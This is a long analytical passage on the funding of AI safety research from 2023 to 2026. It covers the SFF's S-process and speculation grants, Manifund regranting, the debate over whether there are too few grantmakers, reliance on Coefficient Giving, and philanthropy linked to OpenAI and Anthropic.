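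Applicants can exploit this process by claiming they could use more money. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the value of each extra dollar to a project falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the project can use no more. If a project can use $100,000 and already has $50,000, the evaluator values the next dollar at half as much as the first. If the founders convince the evaluator that they could use $200,000, that figure rises to three quarters, so the project beats more of its rivals for the next dollar. Modest applicants can therefore get less than equally good ones who ask for more.

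Oliver Habryka, who helped design the S-process, has since estimated how much time this sort of delegation takes. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), he advised donors to allow about 50 hours to choose projects themselves, or 10 to choose evaluators they don't already know. A donor who brings a trusted evaluator might need only two or three. New evaluators should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each later round. His platform doesn't require them to look at every application, so they can keep to subjects they know.

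A funding round can go badly even with good software. Manifund quotes a statement by the organisers of the SFF's 2026 process, which says it "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays. The organisers also declined to forward some grants that evaluators had recommended.

### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes months to run an S-process round, but its speculators can approve a speculation grant in as little as a week. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* put the speculators' combined budget at about $4 million. That budget had grown to about $20 million by February 2025.

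The SFF uses the next ordinary round to check the speculators' choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains how, using an imaginary speculator called Alice:

1. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant to an institute, which leaves her with $150,000.
2. The institute also enters the next round. If the recommenders think it should get $120,000 in total, it receives another $70,000. If they would have given it only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 it already has.
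3. The recommenders' ratings put a value on Alice's grant, measured against the best dollar spent in the whole round. Here they value her $50,000 at $33,000.
4. Tallinn decides how generously to top up the speculators' budgets. If he triples these values, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for future grants.

If the recommenders had valued the grant at only $10,000, Alice would have got back $30,000 and finished with $180,000. (None of this money is hers. It only measures how much the SFF will listen to her.)

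Some of these grants were larger than the recommenders wanted. In the first round of 2023 they settled on $116,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had already received a speculation grant of $315,000 and kept it. FAR AI, by contrast, had received $170,000 before a recommendation for just over $2 million.

The system gives more money to speculators whose choices the recommenders like, and does so within months, usually long before anyone knows whether a project has worked. A speculator could therefore do well by predicting the recommenders' tastes. A donor who trusts the recommenders still benefits, because the system finds more people who can apply the same judgement quickly. Speculators may also back projects they expect the recommenders to dislike, if they are willing to have less to spend next time.

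### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund gave its regrantors more freedom than this. It launched its programme in July 2023 with 14 of them, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, and about $2 million in total, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. Manifund described the process:

1. A donor gives money to Manifund's charity and divides it among regrantors.
2. A regrantor finds a project, usually talks to the people behind it, and publishes an explanation of the grant.
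3. Manifund checks that the grant is genuine, legal and within its mission, and then pays it.

Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks. The FTX Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Manifund's were volunteers at first, partly because its co-founder Austin Chen was unsure how to pay them without creating bad incentives.

Manifund easily found people willing to give out money. In the first *Manifund* newsletter (Austin, 2023), a week after the launch, Chen reported that 15 people had applied for budgets. Manifund had accepted two, shortlisted four more, and was thinking about how to raise the money for them. But its existing regrantors had been slower to spend than he expected, so giving more people budgets did not immediately lead to more grants.

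Critics also worried about favouritism. Chen and his wife, who both worked on Manifund, each had $50,000 to give away, and an anonymous commenter thought this looked like handing out privileges to friends. Chen answered that they needed to make grants themselves to build a good website for other regrantors, and that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her. Manifund published all of her grants, so the critic could look them up.

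Some of the early grants look very good in hindsight. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculated that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given away in total.

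This shows that the regrantors spotted a group that a large funder would later want to support. It's weaker evidence that the group's research has done much good. Timaeus also got money from Lightspeed and the SFF in 2023, so it might well have survived without Manifund.

More generally, Manifund argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because almost anyone experienced in the field knows a few promising people whom others have missed, but soon runs out of them. If that's right, a funder can get more out of scarce judgement by giving 20 people small budgets than by giving one person a large one. Manifund was raising money for regranting when it made this argument, and it chose which successes to cite after seeing the results.

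### The argument of 2026

By 2026 the field had much more money, and the question of who should give it out had become more pressing. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

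Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient's AI governance team, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including managers and advisers. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If the 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, that's $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell had also regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time for them.

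Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the SFF, didn't see how this could be true. He named five organisations, including MATS and Apollo Research, that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. The SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or the SFF is doing harm and should stop.

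Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

| Reason | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| It wants to rely less on Coefficient | Money from other funders |
| It could use more money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar | Projects above the bar |
| Its needs have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't keep re-checking | Grantmakers |
| It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate | Grantmakers |

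The second column is an interpretation of his reasons, and it suggests that hiring grantmakers would fix only some of the gaps Alexander had noticed. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser also thought that his team would spend most of its new staff time on a different job from the SFF's. Staff would work out what the field lacked, design an organisation to provide it, and look for a founder. This takes far more time per dollar granted than answering applications, and Coefficient had closed a call for proposals to make time for it.

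### Twenty-eight people for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, thought the number of grantmakers was not the limit. He divided his estimate of 1,400 people working on AI safety by about 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people each. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants, and many grants were renewals, which he expected to need less checking.

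A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that the right comparison was with everyone who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. Grantmakers bring people into the field and help existing organisations with plans and hiring. Abramovitch objected that if the field had one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some of the grantmakers should do something else. He also thought a surplus of money might be a reason for grantmakers to start projects themselves.

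His ratio shows that monitoring existing grantees shouldn't take 50 people all year. It is a much weaker guide to the work of choosing them, because grantmakers also have to read the applications they reject. The LTFF, for instance, rejected more than two-thirds of its applications in the year to March 2023, so dividing the number of funded people by the number of grantmakers would miss most of the reading. Another commenter suggested using part-time outside reviewers, as large public funders do, and the S-process already works much like that.

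### Lower standards, or more staff?

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, funders in the field were already investigating less thoroughly than a year before. Others wanted Coefficient to lower its hiring standards. Muehlhauser had written that it often hired fewer people than planned in a hiring round, and Robi Rahman asked why it didn't offer the job to the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that many applicants didn't meet its standards and managers had little time to supervise them. Rahman suggested hiring more managers.

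The outcome of the hiring round annoyed people further. Coefficient had extended its deadline because of "insufficient applications", but in a rejection email that one applicant posted in June, it reported receiving more than 1,500. One applicant concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary, but 1,500 people can apply without many of them being suited to the job. Still, if each missing grantmaker really leaves $30 million unspent for a year, it's hard to see why a slightly weaker candidate would be worse than nobody. The best answer is that a careless grantmaker can fund something harmful. One commenter gave Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as an example of a decision that looks bad in hindsight.

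Aaron Scher asked what evidence would show that a field needs more grantmakers, and sketched four situations:

| | Little money | Lots of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers matter, because they have to choose, but a few may be enough | Existing grantmakers could lower the bar, though more staff would help to avoid harmful grants |
| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should do other work, or raise money | Unclear; perhaps they should stop hiring and start projects |

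He thought 2026 was closest to the bottom right. If so, the case for more grantmakers depends on whether they can create good organisations that would not otherwise exist. Muehlhauser reported strong success with this, and Hazell knew of impressive cases too sensitive to publish, but Scher had seen no evidence to justify much confidence. Neither Muehlhauser nor Hazell had published a comparison between organisations that grantmakers set out to create and those that applied for funding, which would help most.

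Coefficient has grown since Cotra worked alone. According to Manifund, it had 43 people on AI-focused grantmaking teams by November 2026. In October 2023, the three teams that dealt with AI had 15 people, some of whom also worked on other subjects. The 43 would account for most of Hazell's worldwide range, so either his range is too low or many of them don't investigate grants. In September Coefficient publicly invited founders to propose new AI safety organisations, and by mid-October its careers page listed no open jobs. It may have hired enough people, or it may only have been between hiring rounds.

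### What this says about 2023

Muehlhauser's argument doesn't apply directly to 2023, because he wanted people to find founders for new organisations, while Cotra lacked the time to consider many existing proposals. Her shortage is more plausible, since one person could not cover a field of several hundred researchers.

But more grantmakers would not have helped everyone who went without money that year. In July, the LTFF put the bottom 40 per cent of its above-threshold grants on hold. Its managers had already assessed them, so those applicants were waiting for money. In Scher's terms, the small funds were in the top left of the table, with many strong applicants and little money to give them.

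More staff at Open Philanthropy might not have been enough for someone who wanted $1 million to start a laboratory. Another colleague for Cotra might have had time to review the proposal properly, but the proposal would still have had to meet the higher bar that Karnofsky set after FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy would have rejected some applicants however many people it employed, and it has not published figures that separate those rejections from the ones caused by lack of time.

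A larger grant to the LTFF would have been the quickest way to help the applicants it had put on hold, and would have taken little of Cotra's time. With much more money, though, the LTFF would soon have needed more grantmakers too, because its managers were part-time and already behind on applications.

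## Did new funders reduce the reliance on a few donors?

Funders other than the largest one now give far more than they did in 2023, but the field still depends heavily on that one funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied 57 per cent of what the three main funders gave to AI safety in 2023. In 2025 it supplied about 72 per cent of what a longer list of funders gave. Its share for 2026 should be about 54 per cent if everyone gives what they plan to. But some of those plans are uncertain, and some of the new funds get money from the same donor.

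### When the main donor changes its mind

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had recommended to it, and put off entering new fields. Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) estimated that the affected areas received less than 5 per cent of the foundation's annual grants. At the 2023 rate of giving, that could be up to about $37 million a year across all causes, including animal welfare. The SFF and the LTFF together gave about $34 million to AI safety in 2023, so a cut that was small for Good Ventures could be more than the other main funders could replace. Berger apologised to grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

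The announcement did not list the areas. Todd made his own list in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* in December 2024, just after evaluating applications for the SFF. It included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally), and organisations in the rationality community, such as Lightcone and MIRI, which had once been the largest technical alignment group. Todd also noted that most work on agent foundations, theoretical alignment research on what it means for a system to have goals, fell below Open Philanthropy's bar.

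Todd guessed that organisations in the categories he listed could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. He estimated that these organisations faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than usual in the SFF round. These are one evaluator's rough figures, but they show how one foundation's preferences can steer research, since two equally promising projects could have very different odds of being funded.

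Moskovitz replied to some of the many readers who attributed the withdrawal to public relations, an explanation he thought was too narrow. He had long deferred to Open Philanthropy on grants he wasn't convinced by, but being asked to defend them still took up his attention and caused him stress. In San Francisco, for example, people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because a group that had received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later backed the man. Since a donor's attention doesn't grow with his fortune, a field that wants to try many unusual things may need many donors, even if one of them could afford to fund everything.

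By October 2025 Good Ventures had dropped some of its exclusions and was again willing to consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. But an organisation with a few months' reserves could not have waited that long. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* believed that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had lost significant funding for digital sentience. It had raised some money elsewhere, but without long-term commitments.

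A dominant donor may also discourage criticism. In the discussion under Berger's announcement, Oliver Habryka said Moskovitz's decisions had had a "chilling effect", and Moskovitz accepted this, though he had not intended one. But the discussion also contains a lot of blunt criticism of Good Ventures, much of it from Habryka, whose organisation had lost its funding. Another reader said the movement's largest donor was also the one its members complained about most. The size of the effect is unknown, because public discussion doesn't reveal how many grantees kept quiet.

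Habryka had worked on the SFF and Lightspeed Grants partly to bring in other large donors, and *An update from Good Ventures* records his claim that Open Philanthropy discouraged both. Open Philanthropy had also declined to pay for Lightspeed's development. Someone replied that Tallinn was the natural funder, since a programme that depended on Open Philanthropy would hardly be independent of it. Habryka agreed that the refusal was not a crazy decision, but thought the discouragement had done more harm. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

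### The case for a dominant funder

A large funder can employ specialists whom a small one cannot afford. Todd, who wanted more donors, still described Open Philanthropy as having more than 20 extremely smart people working out where to give. One funder with a view of the whole field can also notice when nobody is working on a problem, or when several groups are about to do the same experiment. It can spare applicants from writing several proposals and waiting for an answer to each. A single funder also avoids the problem Habryka saw before Lightspeed, when donors each held back to see whether another would pay.

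A single funder also makes it less likely that a harmful project will get funded, as Linch noted about small grants. One participant in the Good Ventures discussion thought that FTX's rapid spending had supported things that looked bad and were bad, and had also damaged Open Philanthropy's reputation. The participant wanted a variety of funders and careful control of the movement's reputation, but did not expect to get both.

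Most technical research is unlikely to do serious harm, so the greater danger is that funders overlook a good idea. Suppose one expert funder has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing a promising approach. Four less expert funders might each have a 30 per cent chance of making the same mistake, but if they judge independently, the chance that all four make it is less than 1 per cent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because the people who run them read the same forums and ask one another for advice.

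In 2026 the SFF tried to get some of the benefits of coordination without a single funder by asking a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. According to Manifund, the panel had no power to approve or veto anything, and the SFF later admitted that it had wrongly suggested otherwise. Outside advisers in this field tend to compete for the same grants as the groups they assess, and the four panel members the SFF has named include the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, which both received SFF money in 2023.

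### What became of the entrants of 2023

Companies and governments announced four programmes during 2023 that seemed likely to widen the field's support.

| Programme | Announced sum | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy | Ran as a two-year programme; the agency now has a joint programme with the US military's research agency |
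| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | Became a permanent government institute |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | $10 million | Paid out mostly in 2024 and 2025; apparently winding down |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | OpenAI dissolved the team behind it in May 2024 |

The National Science Foundation's programme was open to American universities and nonprofits studying subjects such as how to make systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and how to understand their internal logic. It brought in government money, but a quarter of its budget came from the donor the field already relied on. Its nearest successor is AI Forge, which the foundation runs with DARPA, the military research agency. AI Forge funds research on interpretability, control and robustness at American universities, with one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

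The British taskforce was much larger and has lasted. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Much of its work is testing models with its own staff, so it mainly created jobs rather than grants. That helped people like Alexandra Souly, who went there after her Open Philanthropy grant, but did little for those who wanted to pursue their own ideas.

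The Frontier Model Forum is an association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It set up its fund mainly to develop better ways to evaluate and red-team models (red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses). An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered the money until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. The fund named its most recent grantees in December 2025. Manifund found no new ones in 2026, and the Forum has reserved the remaining money for narrowly defined projects.

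OpenAI's grants best suited the kind of person who applied to the LTFF, because they were open to individual researchers and graduate students. The company wanted work on interpretability, on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model helps to train a stronger one. It announced the programme in December 2023 and broke up the Superalignment team five months later. Manifund's bulletin doesn't list the grants among current funding sources.

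The funding promised through the programmes came to $35 million, excluding the British taskforce and Open Philanthropy's contribution. Over two years, that is $17.5 million a year, a little over a fifth of what the three main funders gave in 2023. This was a useful temporary addition, but most of it came as a single sum, and an organisation can't hire permanent staff with money from a programme that may not run again.

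### New calls for technical research

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its technical safety grants rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. This increase was probably the most important change for alignment researchers since the shortage, but it also made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

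The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute runs, draws on a wider group of funders. It has more than £27 million from philanthropies and companies, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The backers have not published how much each gave, so it is impossible to tell whether the project could continue if any one of them withdrew.

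Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, gave just over $10 million to 27 academic projects in 2025. It closed three more calls for AI safety proposals in 2026, including a joint call, worth up to $10 million in total, with Google DeepMind and others. By November it had not announced any recipients from these calls, although it had promised decisions on two of them by the summer. The head of its AI safety programme left in July for the OpenAI Foundation.

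Other announcements came to less than people expected. In late 2024, Todd cited the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as a sign of new donors. The fund at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have materialised. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but researchers can't use it to pay salaries.

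### Who gives the money in late 2026

The best overview is Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is one of the funders on the list, and many of its figures for the others are estimates from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
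| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | No |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Yes |
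| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | $10 million | Yes |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | $1.2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** | |

Coefficient's share is 72 per cent for 2025 (409 ÷ 566) and 54 per cent for 2026 (1,000 ÷ 1,852). Neither is strictly comparable with the 57 per cent for 2023, because that count covered only three funders, and adding funders to a list lowers the largest one's share even if nothing else changes. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so its row counts other people's money. Some dollars appear twice, for example when Coefficient pays BlueDot, which then makes grants. The 2026 column is also a forecast.

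The share is sensitive to these choices:

| What is counted | Largest funder's share |
|---|---|
| 2023, three main funders | 57% |
| 2025, the same three | 92% |
| 2025, everyone listed | 72% |
| 2026, everyone listed | 54% |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation and with Longview at its 2025 level | 68% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with 2023, and it suggests that concentration increased sharply. Coefficient grew, the SFF stayed about the same size, and the LTFF shrank to almost nothing before it closed. The row still gives a somewhat unfair picture of the field as a whole because it leaves out the new funders.

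The last two rows test the weakest forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November, and Longview has taken down the page that stated its $200 million target. Coefficient's $1 billion figure is uncertain too, and it covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI. If a fifth of it goes to other risks, Coefficient's share falls to 48 per cent. Its public database and announcements show about $527 million of AI and related grants in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It publishes many grants late, so the rest may still appear.

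For a researcher whose proposal was rejected, the amount other funders give may matter more than Coefficient's share. In 2023 the other two main funders gave about $34 million. In 2025 the other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157 million, and they expect to give $852 million in 2026. Some, but not most, of this growth comes from counting more funders.

Much of the new money is out of reach for people who don't already know a grantmaker. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient has some open calls, including one for founders, but usually finds its own grantees. Macroscopic and Astralis mostly do the same.

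The new funders also often support work outside technical alignment. Astralis funds international cooperation and efforts to build up AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and its funding figure includes animal welfare. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund, which accepts individuals working on loss of control as well as on security and international agreements. Theoretical alignment researchers still have few plausible funders.

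### The same donors in new funds

A new fund doesn't always bring in a new donor. The SFF had been the main alternative to Moskovitz's money, but in its main round for 2026 he provided $29.0 million, or 46 per cent of the total, while Tallinn provided $34.1 million.

Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, his platform for several donors, in July 2026. It resembles the SFF's process, but he redesigned parts of it to save time and hopes to run a round every month. Some invited people can also make immediate grants on their own authority, and the next round reimburses them. Donors pay a 5 per cent fee on top of their grants, and two-fifths of that fee goes to the evaluators.

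At the launch, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave another $10 million, which gave new donors a reason to join. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million to the first round. The other sums on the launch list were at least $3 million and $2 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and about $300,000 from two individuals. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the $24.3 million total, or 62 per cent. The platform later expected the round to distribute about $45 million, so either other money must have come in or the first donors must have given more. By 1 November the platform had not published the round's results, though Manifold Markets had announced a grant of $275,000.

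Moskovitz had let his foundation cut off Lightcone two years earlier. That he now gives through its platform suggests he distinguishes between supporting an organisation and using its system to choose grants. If he stopped giving, Coefficient, the SFF and Lightcone Commons would all have less money at once. But while he continues, applicants depend less on any one funder's judgment, because three sets of people assess proposals and one may support what another has turned down.

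Those sets overlap, however. Five of Lightcone Commons' 15 evaluators have also had roles at other funders. Habryka and Caleb Parikh helped to run the LTFF, Lowe Lundin heads its successor, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander have evaluated applications for the SFF. An applicant who failed to convince them there will be evaluated by them again. BlueDot also partly depends on Coefficient, which gave it $25.6 million over three years, more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

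Astralis is a clearer case of diversification. Well over a dozen donors in several countries contribute to it and none dominates, so it is less vulnerable to one donor changing their mind, though it does little for technical researchers.

### Money tied to AI companies

The sums that could change the field most come from two AI companies, but so far most of this money is a promise.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson valued its 26 per cent stake in the company at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (October 2026). By late September the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million and had paid out nearly $200 million, about 0.15 per cent of the stake's value. These figures cover all its programmes, including medical research and support for community organisations. In June it was finalising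 more than $130 million for "AI resilience", which also covers biological and cyber security and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of models. It is not known how much of this will reach alignment researchers, and they have no way to apply for it.

The giving promised at Anthropic comes from four sources, which became much more valuable when the company listed its shares in November 2026.

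| Source | Estimated value | When money could move | Who chooses the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable | The company |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | The employees |
| Company match for those pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 | The employees |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some shares from spring 2027, the rest by late 2027 | The founders |

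The figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which draws on news reports and the company's filings. The estimates use share prices from different days, so adding up the column would give a false total.

The fund holds 5 per cent of the company, and the board can add another 2 per cent each time Anthropic's value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives helping workers displaced by AI as its main example of how the fund might be used. It also says that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the business because that research has commercial value too. There is therefore no reason to expect the fund to become a major source of alignment grants.

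Anthropic employees are more likely to support alignment research. The company matches each share that longer-serving staff pledge with three more, so a $1 million pledge becomes a $4 million gift. About half the staff take part. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, and those who use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts, have no deadline for passing the money on. Nonprofits that work on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing to ask for the money, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

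Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the recipients still undecided. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on a combined stake of about $99 billion. Less than a month later, the pledges were worth $112 billion.

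A small part of this money would transform the field. Canelakes valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $144 billion in total. One per cent of that is $1.44 billion, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. But the total had been $156 billion a few days earlier. The $12 billion drop is more than six times what all the funders on Manifund's list combined expect to give this year.

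That volatility is a reason to be cautious about how much independence the new donors will bring. In 2022, the fall in Meta's shares and the collapse of FTX hit the field's two largest donors. If much of the field's money comes from shares in AI companies, one bad year for the industry could reduce many donors' giving at once, even if they make their decisions independently.

Anthropic has already committed money, though not to alignment grants. It has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It had paid out $500,000 of the San Francisco money by late November, to recipients including a food bank and a toy programme. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Its contributions to the Frontier Model Forum's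 fund and the Alignment Project are much smaller but closer to what alignment researchers need.

### Can a donor with a stake in AI be independent?

Somebody whose wealth depends on an AI company has a reason to prefer research that makes the company look safe or helps it sell its products. The influence need not be deliberate. An employee who believes in Anthropic's strategy of building advanced systems while studying their risks will naturally think technical research like Anthropic's is the best use of money. Someone who thinks the companies should stop would fund different work, but has far less to give. Grantees may also hesitate to publish awkward findings about the company that made their donors rich.

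One way for funders to avoid a conflict of interest is to give up their stakes in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their holding into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. In October 2026, Coefficient announced a similar rule for its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies, with the shares going by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient wanted its AI policy work to be free of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect.

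This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Coefficient also funds work on malaria, so a rise in an AI company's shares would still help a cause it supports. Giving away shares doesn't end friendships or loyalties either. Still, donors are easier to trust when they can't personally gain from a decision.

Another answer is to refuse money from major AI companies and their employees, as Astralis does. But if every funder did the same, the field would lose its largest new source of support, including money from people who understand the technical problems unusually well. AI companies can also give outsiders access to their models, which other donors cannot do.

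Companies can instead let someone else choose the grants, as they do in the Alignment Project, which combines their money with philanthropic money under a government institute. This protects researchers better than the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement did. The Forum's fund lost its outside administrator halfway through, which left the Forum's members running a fund for testing systems like their own. A government has its own interests, such as attracting AI investment, but they differ from the companies' interests.

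Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised donors with ties to effective altruism. Research groups that accept their money may be drawn into the dispute. Todd noted in 2024 that many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear dependent on an American organisation. A second donor with the same connections does little to help groups like these.

The most useful test of independence would be whether company-linked donors pay for research that embarrasses the companies. Nobody can run that test yet, because most of the Anthropic money has not been distributed and the OpenAI Foundation has not named its safety grantees.
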